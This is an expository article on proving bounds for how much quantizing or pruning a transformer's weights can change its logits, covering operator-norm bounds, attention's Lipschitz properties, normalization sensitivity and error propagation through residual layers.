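# Bounding how much quantization and pruning can change a transformer's output

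## Quantized and pruned weights, and what a bound on the output says

Quantization and pruning are two ways of making a trained neural network smaller. A neural network calculates its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the results are good. A large language model, a network that continues a text piece by piece, has billions of weights, which take up memory and time whenever the model runs. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, so it needs fewer bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero.

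Subtracting a model's original weights from its quantized or pruned weights shows exactly how much each one changed. The effect on the model's predictions is much harder to determine, and engineers usually measure it by testing. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded most weights of the model Qwen3-32B to four bits and found that its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. But a test covers only the texts in it. If someone could prove a limit on the change in the output from the known change in the weights, that limit could hold for every text, though it would be useful only if it were small enough.

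### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as a chain of fairly simple steps. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a vector of d numbers, where d is often a few thousand. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every later block adds its output. A block replaces the stream's current value x with x + F(N(x)), where N is a normalization step and F is either an attention or a feed-forward mechanism. The two kinds of block alternate, and Qwen3-32B has 64 pairs. Since blocks only add to the stream, an error that enters early stays there unless a later block cancels it.

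Normalization rescales the vector before it enters a block. The version common in recent models divides x by its length ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With the default gain of √d, the result has a length of almost exactly √d regardless of the input, or 64 when d = 4096. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries. Normalization helps in proving a bound because it caps the size of the vectors that the weight matrices multiply.

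Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. Three weight matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model takes the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) of that token's query with its own key and with the key of each earlier token. It divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in the query to get a score. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive shares that sum to one. The model averages the values using those shares and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. Several smaller attention "heads" do this in parallel.

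The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector x separately, computing W_down σ(W_up x). W_up widens the vector, σ applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and W_down narrows the vector again. Many recent models add a third matrix that acts as a gate.

After the last block, the transformer normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, its score as the possible next token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so a model that always picks the most probable token picks the one with the highest logit.

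### Compression as an error in the weights

Write W for a weight matrix and Ŵ for its compressed version. The weight error is the difference, ΔW = Ŵ − W.

*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) defines uniform quantization, the most common scheme, by a step s, an offset and a number of bits b. The procedure divides a weight by s, rounds to the nearest whole number, clips the result to a range of 2ᵇ whole numbers and multiplies by s again. Four bits therefore give 16 grid points. With a step of 0.01, the weight 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Rounding moves a weight within the grid's range by at most half a step, so its entry in ΔW is at most s/2 in size.

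The half-step limit assumes that the grid is even, that each weight is rounded to the nearest point, and that no weight lies beyond the ends of the grid. A weight beyond the end moves to the last grid point, and this clipping error can be larger than s/2. Rounding towards zero, as in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020), can produce an error of almost a full step. NVFP4, the four-bit format that Chen and colleagues used, has an uneven grid. It offers the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, times a scale that 16 neighbouring weights share. The rounding error is at most 0.25 times that scale near zero, but can reach the full scale between 4 and 6. Over whole matrices, the square root of the summed squares of ΔW was about 9.5% of the same quantity for W.

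Pruning a weight w sets the corresponding entry of ΔW to −w and leaves the other entries at zero. This error isn't limited by a step size, only by the size of the removed weights, which is one reason to remove small ones.

### The one-matrix bound

Suppose a vector x enters a matrix W. The original output is Wx, the compressed output is (W + ΔW)x, and they differ by ΔW x. How long can that difference be? The operator norm ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch any input vector, that is, the maximum of ‖ΔW x‖ / ‖x‖ over all nonzero x. Multiplying through by ‖x‖ gives

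‖ΔW x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖x‖.

*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) gives the same bound for all inputs up to a given length R, with an extra term for matrices that have a bias vector. The bound depends on how one measures length. With Euclidean length, ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of ΔW, which software routinely computes. If one measures a vector by its largest absolute entry instead, ‖ΔW‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Some input attains the bound under either choice, so improving it requires knowing more about x.

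The same idea extends from matrices to whole networks. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v. For a matrix, this is the operator norm. The constant is global if the inequality covers all inputs and local if it covers only a bounded region. The function x² has no global Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit, but its local constant between −3 and 3 is 6. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants, and this is the basic tool for bounding how an error propagates through a network's layers.

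Lipschitz constants, though, describe one function at two different inputs. Compression produces two different functions at the same input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, treat the constant throughout as a measure of sensitivity to inputs, and that is the usual perspective, because much of the field grew out of the study of adversarial examples (small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network go wrong). To see how the two problems fit together, let x̂ be the vector that reaches a matrix in the compressed model, already slightly wrong because of compression earlier on. Then

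Ŵx̂ − Wx = ΔW x̂ + W(x̂ − x).

The term ΔW x̂ is new error from changing this matrix's weights. The term W(x̂ − x) is existing input error carried through the matrix, and the input-sensitivity results do apply to it. Those results therefore supply about half of what a bound on compression needs. As recently as 2021, *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* described the theory for weight changes as still elusive, although there was already plenty of work on input changes. *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks trained to withstand input changes were at least as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary networks. A certificate for input changes therefore cannot replace one for weight changes.

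### What a limit on the logits guarantees

Suppose compression provably changes no logit by more than ε. The top token's logit can fall by at most ε, and any other token's can rise by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε. If the original model's logit margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logits, exceeds 2ε, the compressed model has the same top token.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chen and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that token a stays on top if and only if its original lead over each rival j is larger than the amount by which j's logit gains on a's. If all logits rise by 5, no logit gains on another and no prediction changes, although ε is 5. A bound on the differences between logits can therefore be much tighter than a bound on each logit separately. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism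 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, use the factor of two for a related problem, the numerical noise that appears when a computer processes several texts together. They measured the noise on the gap itself, so a factor of one would have been enough and their threshold is more cautious than necessary.

They recorded the logit margin at 32,640 positions for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lets us calculate how many predictions are guaranteed not to change for a given ε.

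| Proven limit on every logit (just under) | Margin needed | Share of positions with that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48% |
| 1 | 2 | 25% |

Margins will differ for other models and texts, but the scale is still a useful guide. A limit of a few tenths would be a strong result, a limit of 1 would be a modest one, and a limit of 100 would be correct but useless.

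Two words cover this distinction. A method is sound if the limits it computes are never smaller than the true change. A bound is vacuous if it is true but so large that it excludes nothing of interest. Soundness alone is cheap, since "the logits move by less than a trillion" is very probably sound for any model in use. The difficulty lies in being sound without being vacuous. Testing has the opposite weakness: the largest change seen in a thousand texts may be a realistic number, but the next text can exceed it. (A certificate, in this literature, is a sound bound computed for one particular network and one particular set of inputs, for instance by software that pushes whole sets of values through the network at once.)

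A sound bound also cannot certify that every prediction stays the same, because some predictions do change. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the four-bit version of Qwen3-32B had a different top token from the original at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions, depending on the text. The small loss in benchmark accuracy suggests that most of these changes are not serious. They tend to occur where the original model had no firm preference. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the original model's uncertainty about the next token and the divergence between its predictions and those of the quantized model.

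The margin condition is already practical when the compressed matrix is the output matrix, because no later layers come between the weight error and the logits. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, used margins this way to find output weights that can be pruned or have their signs flipped, in any combination, without changing any top prediction on a specified set of inputs.

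All of these statements apply to a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from a given text to one set of logits, and they assume that the original and compressed models receive the same text. Writing a paragraph takes hundreds of passes. After the first token on which the models disagree, they continue different texts, and a bound on one pass doesn't limit how much those texts differ. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran one small model on 100 mathematics problems in two 16-bit number formats. The answers diverged on 59 of them, and in the most extreme case the two answers differed in length by 236 tokens.

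A bound that starts from ΔW also usually assumes exact arithmetic, which real hardware does not provide. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty kept the weights fixed and changed only the batch size, from 1 text to 32. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, this changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 positions, about 1%.

### One row of 4,096 weights

A calculation with one row of a weight matrix shows where the trouble with worst-case bounds begins. The row has d = 4096 entries, and the entries of the input vector are all +1 or −1. The input's length is √4096 = 64, the same length that normalization with the default gain produces, so its scale is realistic. If the row is quantized with step s, the error in the output is the sum of 4,096 terms, each a rounding error times +1 or −1.

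In the worst case, every rounding error has size s/2 and every input entry has the same sign as the error it multiplies, so no terms cancel and their sum is d·s/2 = 2048s.

For the typical case, suppose that the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The average squared error of one weight is then s²/12. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance d·s²/12 and a typical size (its standard deviation) of √d·s/√12, about 18.5s. Most of the terms have cancelled. The ratio of worst to typical is

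(d·s/2) ÷ (√d·s/√12) = √(3d),

or about 111.

To express this in the table's units, suppose the row belongs to the output matrix, so that its output is a logit, and 16 grid points run from −0.1 to 0.1. The step is then about 0.0133. The typical error in the logit is about 0.25, while the worst-case limit is about 27. With a limit of 27 on every logit, guaranteeing that the top token stays the same requires a margin of more than 54.

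Using the actual rounding errors, which are available from ΔW, tightens the bound by only a factor of two out of the 111. Evenly spread errors have an average size of s/4, so the worst input of +1s and −1s still produces about 1024s. The rest of the gap comes from the input. One of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sign patterns matches the signs of the errors exactly, and a bound for all inputs has to allow for it, even if no text ever produces it.

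Pruning behaves similarly. If the weights in the row are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, removing the half with the smallest magnitudes gives a worst-case error of about 51 and a typical error, for random signs, of about 1.3. Both errors are larger than for four-bit rounding, but the ratio of worst-case to typical error is smaller.

The typical figure rests on assumptions about rounding that are not literally true. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the s²/12 by assuming that the weights are spread almost evenly within each grid interval, which is safe when the grid has many points and less so when it has 16. Independence is also an idealization, since rounding to the nearest point is a fixed rule. Even so, the estimate does well in practice. *KBBQ* (Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto, 2026) derives a general formula for the error of a dot product from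 similar assumptions (errors that average zero and are uncorrelated), and the calculation above is a special case of it. The paper tests the version for floating-point grids, where the step grows with the size of the number, on matrix multiplications from six models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. For an 8-bit format, the formula predicted a signal-to-noise ratio, after allowing for each matrix's own data, of 28.51 decibels, and the median measurement was 28.42. Moving from that format to a 4-bit one lowered the ratio by 13.24 decibels, compared with a predicted 12.04. The extra drop corresponds to an error about 15% larger than expected, and part of it may come from a difference in how the two formats share their scales.

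In ordinary use, the errors do cancel, and the total comes out near the typical size. But the formula describes averages, so it can't rule out an input that produces a much larger error. A bound that covers every input is 111 times the typical error, even for one row of one matrix and before accounting for attention, with its exponentials and its products of queries and keys.

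## Proofs about a single attention layer

A weight matrix stretches a vector by a factor that depends on the vector's direction but not its length. Attention lacks this property because its input enters three times, through the queries, keys and values. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no fixed factor limits how much it can amplify a change in its input.

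### Why there is no global constant

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Take tokens x₁, …, xₙ and let token i give token j the score a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is the query weight times the key weight. Softmax turns the scores into shares pᵢⱼ, and the output for token i is the average fᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ. The value weight only rescales this, so the proof leaves it out. The slope of fᵢ as xᵢ moves is one entry of the Jacobian, the table of all the partial derivatives:

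∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = pᵢᵢ + a·Varᵢ + a·xᵢ·pᵢᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ).

Token i affects its own output through its value, query and key, which contribute the first, second and third terms, respectively. In the second term, Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens, each weighted by its share of token i's attention.

When xᵢ = 0, every score is zero, all the shares equal 1/n, and the last term vanishes. The slope is then 1/n plus a times the ordinary variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the slope is 67. Moving the outer tokens to 100 and −100 raises it to 6,667. A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the slope everywhere, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

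Intuitively, a token at zero attends to every token equally. Moving it slightly shifts its attention towards the tokens on one side, and if the other tokens lie far apart, even a small shift changes their weighted average a lot. Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vectors, multiple heads and all the common norms, and they show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't prevent this.

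They also propose a replacement called L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by minus the squared distance between query and key, divided by the same square root as before. A token's share then shrinks exponentially with its squared distance from the query, so distant tokens can no longer add much to the variance. L2 attention has a global constant, but only if the query and key matrices are identical. When vectors are measured by their largest entry, the bound on this constant grows only like the logarithm of the number of tokens. Its length-dependent part rises from about 18 at a thousand tokens to about 42 at a million. But L2 attention is a different architecture, so someone who wants to quantize an existing dot-product model would have to retrain it to make the switch.

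### The same effect from an error in the weights

The theorem is about changes to the input, but an example from Budzinskiy and colleagues also applies to compression, which changes the weights. Suppose two tokens have equal scores (x, x), so that each gets half the attention, and the scores then change to (1 + δ)x and (1 − δ)x. A weight error can cause this change. Suppose the key matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, the two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query is (x, x) after scaling. Changing the diagonal of the key matrix from (1, 1) to (1 + δ, 1 − δ) then produces exactly those scores. The operator norm of this weight error is δ.

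The scores now differ by 2δx, and the larger share is 1/(1 + e^(−2δx)). For a one percent error (δ = 0.01), that share is about 0.55 at x = 10, 0.88 at x = 100 and 1.00 at x = 1000. As the scores grow, the same relative error in the weights goes from having almost no effect to completely changing where the token attends.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) estimated a quantity that indicates how large a score can get for token vectors of the size that occurs in practice. It was on the order of 100 to 1,000 in the pretrained models GPT-2 (a text generator from 2019) and BERT (an older model that encodes text instead of continuing it). This doesn't mean that ordinary text often produces two tied scores that large, but a bound for all inputs has to allow for them.

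The example differs from the theorem in an important way, because the share rises from a half to one and then stops. Attention always outputs an average of the values, so the output stays within their range however wrong the scores are. The ratio of output change to weight error can therefore be very large, but the output change itself is limited.

### From errors in queries, keys and values to the output

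Both facts, the sensitivity and the cap, appear in a bound that takes only a few lines to derive. Write q for one token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value of token j, and dₕ for the number of entries in a query. The score is q·kⱼ/√dₕ. Suppose that compression changes the three vectors by Δq, Δkⱼ and Δvⱼ. The score then changes by

(Δq·kⱼ + q·Δkⱼ + Δq·Δkⱼ)/√dₕ.

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Let every input vector have length at most R, and let r_Q and r_K be the relative errors of the query and key matrices, meaning ‖ΔW_Q‖/‖W_Q‖ and ‖ΔW_K‖/‖W_K‖. Then no score changes by more than

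η = S(r_Q + r_K + r_Q·r_K), where S = R²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√dₕ.

S is the largest score possible given the norms. Many recent models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text, but rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the formula still holds.

Next come the shares. If no score moves by more than η, the absolute changes in the shares add up to at most η. They also never add up to more than 2, because both the old and the new shares are positive and sum to one. The last step splits the change in the output into the average of the value errors, taken with the new shares, and the effect of the new shares on the old values. The total is at most

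‖ΔW_V‖·R + min(η, 2)·‖W_V‖·R.

The output matrix can then amplify this error, and quantizing or pruning that matrix adds another error, which the one-matrix bound limits. If the inputs already contain an error from earlier layers, Δq, Δkⱼ and Δvⱼ grow too.

Suppose S = 100, the low end of the range that Castin and colleagues found. A 1% error in each matrix then gives η = 2.01, which is past the cap, so the bound places no restriction on where the token attends. To keep η below 0.1, the relative errors have to stay below about 0.05%. The four-bit version of Qwen3-32B in the previous section had a relative weight error of about 9.5%, which is about 190 times as large. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 9.5% uses the root of the summed squares and not the operator norm.

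Budzinskiy and colleagues prove a more detailed bound of the same form. They treat quantization as a relative rounding error in every input to a matrix multiplication, so the bound covers rounded activations as well as rounded weights. It also includes the errors of the arithmetic itself. Like the bound above, it has one part proportional to the input length and another proportional to its cube, because the query, key and value each contribute one factor of the length. For the query and key matrices, it uses norms computed after replacing every entry by its absolute value. This makes the proof general, but it means the bound cannot account for cancellation between positive and negative entries. The calculation with one row of 4,096 weights showed how much difference such cancellation can make.

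### Bounds for inputs of limited length

The other half of the problem is error from earlier layers, and bounding its effect does require a Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite constant on any closed and bounded set of inputs, because it is continuously differentiable. They object that this constant depends on the size of the set, so the next question is how it depends on that size.

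For one head, before the output matrix, Budzinskiy and colleagues prove that the local constant is at most

‖W_V‖(1 + κM‖X‖²), with M = 2‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√dₕ.

‖X‖ is the length of the longest token vector in the text. The 1 accounts for the change in output when the inputs move but the shares stay fixed. If no input vector moves by more than some distance, their average moves no further than that, and the value matrix stretches the result by at most ‖W_V‖. The other term accounts for the change in the shares, which occurs because moving an input changes the scores. M contains a 2 because both the query and the key move. One factor of ‖X‖ comes from the vector that the moving query or key multiplies, and the other comes from the values that the new shares reweight. For tokens of length R, M‖X‖² is 2S.

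κ measures how undecided the attention is. Divide the tokens into two groups in whatever way comes closest to splitting the attention evenly. If one group has total share P, then κ = 4P(1 − P), taken for the most undecided position in the text. An even split gives κ = 1, the maximum. If a single token takes 99% of the attention, κ is about 0.04, and the indirect term shrinks by a factor of 25. Trained language models do tend to concentrate their attention on a few tokens, which sounds encouraging, although two tokens with half each are also "a few" and give κ = 1. A bound meant for every text has to use κ = 1 unless something rules out a tie.

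The number of tokens does not appear in this bound. Budzinskiy and colleagues report that concurrent work by Emadi (2026), *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, established the special case for Euclidean length without position rotations. They also use a result by Yudin and colleagues (2025) that the operator norm of softmax's Jacobian is at most s₁(1 − s₁ + s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the largest and second-largest shares. This expression is never more than 1/2 and, like κ, falls towards zero as one token's share approaches one.

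Castin and colleagues had earlier proved what looks like a contradictory result. For attention in which each token sees only itself and earlier tokens, as in a language model, their bound is

√3·‖W_V‖·(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)^(1/2),

where A is the query and key matrices combined into one and divided by √dₕ, so that ‖A‖R² is again a limit on the scores. This grows like √n. Nor is that slack in the proof, at least for attention without the restriction to earlier tokens. They show that some inputs really do reach at least √(n − 1)/2 when the value matrix is the identity, as long as n is below a threshold that grows exponentially with the possible scores. With scores in the hundreds, no text is long enough to cross it.

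The two results are consistent, but they measure changes to a text differently. Castin and colleagues take the square root of the summed squared changes of all n tokens, while Budzinskiy and colleagues take the largest change of any token. Suppose that every token in a text attends to the same one, and that only this token moves, by a distance e. Both measures equal e at the input. All n outputs then move by e, so the largest change is still e, but the root of the summed squares is √n·e. The factor √n arises because the error reaches all n tokens, even though it doesn't grow at any of them. The per-token measure suits next-token scores better, because they depend on the final vector at one position.

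The table shows the values of the bounds for ‖W_V‖ = 1, κ = 1 and a limit of 100 on the scores. The third row is another bound for extremely long texts, which Castin and colleagues give following earlier work by Geshkovski and others.

| Bound on one head's constant | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzinskiy and colleagues, largest change of any token | 201 | 201 | 201 |
| Castin and colleagues, all tokens together | 574 | 5,480 | 54,800 |
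| Castin and colleagues, long-text bound | 2 × 10⁸⁹ | 2 × 10⁸⁹ | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| First row converted to all tokens together (times √n) | 636 | 6,360 | 63,600 |

After conversion, the first two bounds differ by little more than 10%. The long-text bound also does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with the squared token length. The newer result's main advance is removing that exponential.

Castin and colleagues tested how close real text comes to the worst case. They took passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles and recorded the vectors entering particular attention layers. The local Lipschitz constant is the most that a layer's Jacobian can stretch a vector. The Jacobian has up to 76,800 rows, too many to write out, so they found this constant by applying the Jacobian repeatedly to a vector. In pretrained BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant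 grew roughly like n^(1/4), which is about 3 at 100 tokens, where √n is 10. It did grow like √n on inputs they built by hand, with one token on its own and all the others in a single cluster. For BERT, the artificial token vectors were about as long as real ones, but for the random GPT-2 they had to be almost four times longer.

In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow even faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that R, the length of the token vectors, is fixed. In GPT-2, the length of these vectors after normalization seems to vary with the length of the text. The n^(1/4) rate was found in some models on short passages, so I would not extrapolate it to a language model reading 100,000 tokens.

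A further theorem in the same paper helps explain the gap between real text and the worst case. As all the token vectors are scaled up together, the local constant eventually stops depending on their length and settles below ‖W_V‖√n, except on a set of inputs with zero volume. Once the scores are large enough, one token receives essentially all the attention, and a small change no longer affects the shares. The exceptions are essentially inputs with tied scores, as in the (x, x) example, and near them the constant can grow with R². Real attention is less extreme than this limit, since a token usually attends to several others, but the large constants seem to come mostly from near-ties between high scores.

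In large language models, one coordinate is often much larger than the rest in every token, and a bound can use this. Budzinskiy and colleagues give a version of their bound for this case, in which the large coordinate multiplies only its own column of each weight matrix and the full matrices multiply only the smaller coordinates. In the extreme case where the other coordinates are zero, the indirect term shrinks by a factor between 1 and d², depending on the weights. But a proof for all inputs can't assume such a coordinate exists unless it also proves that every input produces one.

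### Bounds around one known input

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) gets a tighter bound by comparing fewer pairs of inputs. A Lipschitz constant for a region covers every pair of points in it, but showing that a small disturbance can't change a classifier's answer only requires comparing each disturbed input with the original input X. The paper's method, LoFAST, bounds the largest change in attention's output over all inputs within a distance ε of X.

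LoFAST splits the change in the output into two parts. The first part keeps the attention shares at their original values and moves only the tokens. This is a linear operation, so its largest effect is a singular value, which LoFAST computes exactly. It treats all the heads, and the residual connection if there is one, as a single matrix. This preserves any cancellation between them, which would be lost by bounding each head separately and adding the results. The second part covers the change in the shares. LoFAST bounds the change in the scores, which softmax doesn't enlarge, and multiplies that bound by the size of the values. Havens and colleagues found that the first part, which they can compute exactly, dominates. Yudin and colleagues showed that softmax at least halves the change in the scores, so the bound on the second part could be halved too.

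They apply the bound layer by layer to vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. If the whole vector of output scores moves by at most δ, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most √2·δ, so the answer stays the same if the top score leads by more than that. (The factor was 2 in the previous section because the limit there applied to each logit separately.) On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two standard small-image datasets, this gave non-vacuous certificates for unmodified dot-product attention, while an earlier analysis based on local Lipschitz constants gave only vacuous ones on CIFAR-10. They also used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging disturbance and found changes reasonably close to the proven limits.

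This result is a counterexample to the idea that dot-product attention can't be certified, but it is less useful as a template for certifying compression. The end-to-end analysis requires every layer other than attention to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which ordinary language models don't satisfy. The certificates also concern changes to the input, not the weights. For weight errors at one known input, no bound is needed, because running the original and compressed models gives the exact difference. A bound centred on one X applies to another text only if ε is large enough to cover it.

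### What normalization changes

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For two reasons, I think this is mostly not why bounds for transformers fail.

Any useful bound on compression error has to limit the size of the inputs, whether or not the layer uses attention. Having a global Lipschitz constant doesn't remove this requirement. A plain matrix W has one, yet its compression error ΔW x still grows without limit as x grows.

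Transformers impose that limit by normalizing each token before it reaches attention. As Castin and colleagues note, normalization without mean subtraction amounts to placing every token on a sphere of radius one, with the gain absorbed into the weight matrices. The construction in the proof, with one token at zero and the others arbitrarily far away, can't occur on a sphere. Attention therefore has a finite constant on the inputs it can receive. In the table's example the constant is 201, which is far too large because the output is allowed to change by only a few tenths of a logit and there are dozens of layers.

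Normalization has a sensitivity of its own, however. Its Jacobian has an operator norm of at most

g/√(‖x‖² + ε),

where g is the largest gain and ε is now the tiny constant in the normalization formula. With g = 64, a residual stream of length 64 passes an error on at its original size, and one of length 640 shrinks it tenfold. A stream of length 1 enlarges it up to 64 times. With LayerNorm it is the length after subtracting the mean that counts, so even a long vector is dangerous if its entries are nearly equal.

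Because of ε, the factor stays finite even at zero, so normalization followed by attention has a global Lipschitz constant, although attention alone doesn't. But the constant is too large to be useful. If ε is 0.004 (about a millionth per entry for d = 4096), normalization can enlarge an error up to 1,000 times. Combined with the factor of 201 from attention, the constant could be as high as 201,000. The problem near zero, which arose inside attention in the proof, now arises in the normalization step before it.

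To improve on 201,000, a proof has to show that the norm of the residual stream stays above some minimum. Normalization caps the norm of attention's input, but nothing in the architecture guarantees a minimum norm for the residual stream, because a block can cancel what earlier blocks added. Budzinskiy and colleagues have to assume such a minimum in their theorem about the whole network.

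## Proofs that carry the error through every layer

To turn limits for single layers into a limit for a whole network, a proof must account for three quantities at each block. These are the error arriving from earlier blocks, how much the block can enlarge that error, and how much error the block's own compressed weights add. End-to-end proofs mostly combine these quantities in the same way but differ in how large they turn out to be.

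### The recursion

Let x_m be the residual stream after block m of the original model, and x̂_m the stream at the same point in the compressed model. Write B_m for the function that the original block computes, including its residual connection, and B̂_m for the compressed version. Adding and subtracting B_m(x̂_{m−1}) gives

x̂_m − x_m = [B̂_m(x̂_{m−1}) − B_m(x̂_{m−1})] + [B_m(x̂_{m−1}) − B_m(x_{m−1})].

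As with a single matrix, the left bracket is new error, and Ψ_m denotes a limit on its size. The right bracket is inherited error, which the block enlarges by at most its Lipschitz constant Λ_m. If E_m is the size of the error after block m, then

E_m ≤ Λ_m·E_{m−1} + Ψ_m.

Suppose the two models start from the same token vectors, so that E_0 = 0. Then E_1 ≤ Ψ_1, E_2 ≤ Λ_2Ψ_1 + Ψ_2, and E_3 ≤ Λ_3Λ_2Ψ_1 + Λ_3Ψ_2 + Ψ_3. After D blocks,

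E_D ≤ Σ_m Ψ_m · (Λ_{m+1} · Λ_{m+2} ⋯ Λ_D).

Each block's new error Ψ is multiplied by the amplification factors Λ of all later blocks, so errors from the early blocks usually dominate the sum. Λ affects the total far more than Ψ does. With 96 blocks that each inject an error of 1, the total is about 10 if every Λ is 0.9, exactly 96 if every Λ is 1, about 94,000 at Λ = 1.1, and about 8 × 10²⁸ at Λ = 2. Halving the weight error halves Ψ, which only halves these totals.

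The difference can be split in more than one way. *LoopQ* (2026), a paper on quantizing language models that run the same block repeatedly, splits it as above. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) instead measures the new error at x_{m−1}, the input that the original model produces, and therefore requires the Lipschitz constant of the compressed block. This has a practical advantage because anyone can record x_{m−1} by running the original model. The sum has the same form in both cases.

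### Why a residual connection keeps the factor above 1

Since a block outputs x + F(N(x)), its outputs for two inputs x̂ and x differ by

(x̂ − x) + [F(N(x̂)) − F(N(x))].

Let K_m be the Lipschitz constant of normalization and the attention or feed-forward layer together. The length of this sum is then at most (1 + K_m)‖x̂ − x‖. The 1 comes from the residual connection, which copies the old error forward unchanged. So Λ_m = 1 + K_m, which is never below 1 and equals 1 only if the output of the attention or feed-forward layer doesn't depend on x.

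The factor 1 + K_m comes from the triangle inequality, which adds the lengths of two vectors as if they pointed the same way. Suppose a block added −x/2 to the stream x. It would halve every error, but K_m would be 1/2, so the bound would allow the error to grow by half. The bound would be 3 times too large for one block and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ times too large for 96 such blocks. Chen and colleagues found some of this cancellation in trained models, where the error a block adds tends to oppose the error from earlier blocks, which slows the growth with depth. A proof could use this only by showing that it happens for every input, which requires knowing the error's direction as well as its length.

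Removing the residual connections would remove the 1. But Budzinskiy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that without these connections, a transformer's Lipschitz constant shrinks rapidly with depth, and the vectors of different tokens lose the differences the model needs to compute anything useful.

### The perturbation lemma for feed-forward networks

The best-known result of this type comes from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, and was later used for transformers. They were trying to explain why networks that fit their training data also do well on new data, not to study compression. Their argument depends on how much random noise the weights can take before the outputs change by a given amount, so they needed a limit on the effect of a weight error.

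Their network has D layers and no residual connections, biases or attention. It multiplies the input by W₁, applies ReLU (which replaces negative entries by zero), multiplies by W₂, and so on up to W_D. Let r_i = ‖ΔW_i‖/‖W_i‖ be the relative error of layer i in the operator norm for Euclidean length. If the input has length at most R and no r_i exceeds 1/D, the output changes by at most

e · R · (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_D‖) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_D),

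where e is 2.718….

The proof applies the recursion layer by layer. ReLU never enlarges a difference and maps zero to zero, so the vector entering layer i of the original network has length at most R·‖W₁‖⋯‖W_{i−1}‖. Changing layer i adds an error of at most ‖ΔW_i‖ times that length, and each later layer j of the changed network multiplies the error by at most ‖W_j‖(1 + r_j). Every term in the sum therefore contains the product of all the layers' norms, one r_i, and some extra factors of 1 + r_j. The condition r_j ≤ 1/D keeps the product of these extra factors below e, because (1 + 1/D)^D is less than e.

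For a 96-layer network, the condition allows a relative error of about 1% per layer. Four-bit rounding is well outside that if its relative error in the operator norm is anything like the 9.5% that Chen and colleagues measured with a different norm. But the condition only makes the formula neat. Solving the same recursion without it gives

R · (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_D‖) · [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)⋯(1 + r_D) − 1],

which holds for weight errors of any size. With 96 layers, the bracket is 1.7 when every r_i is 1/96, and about 6,100 when every r_i is 9.5%.

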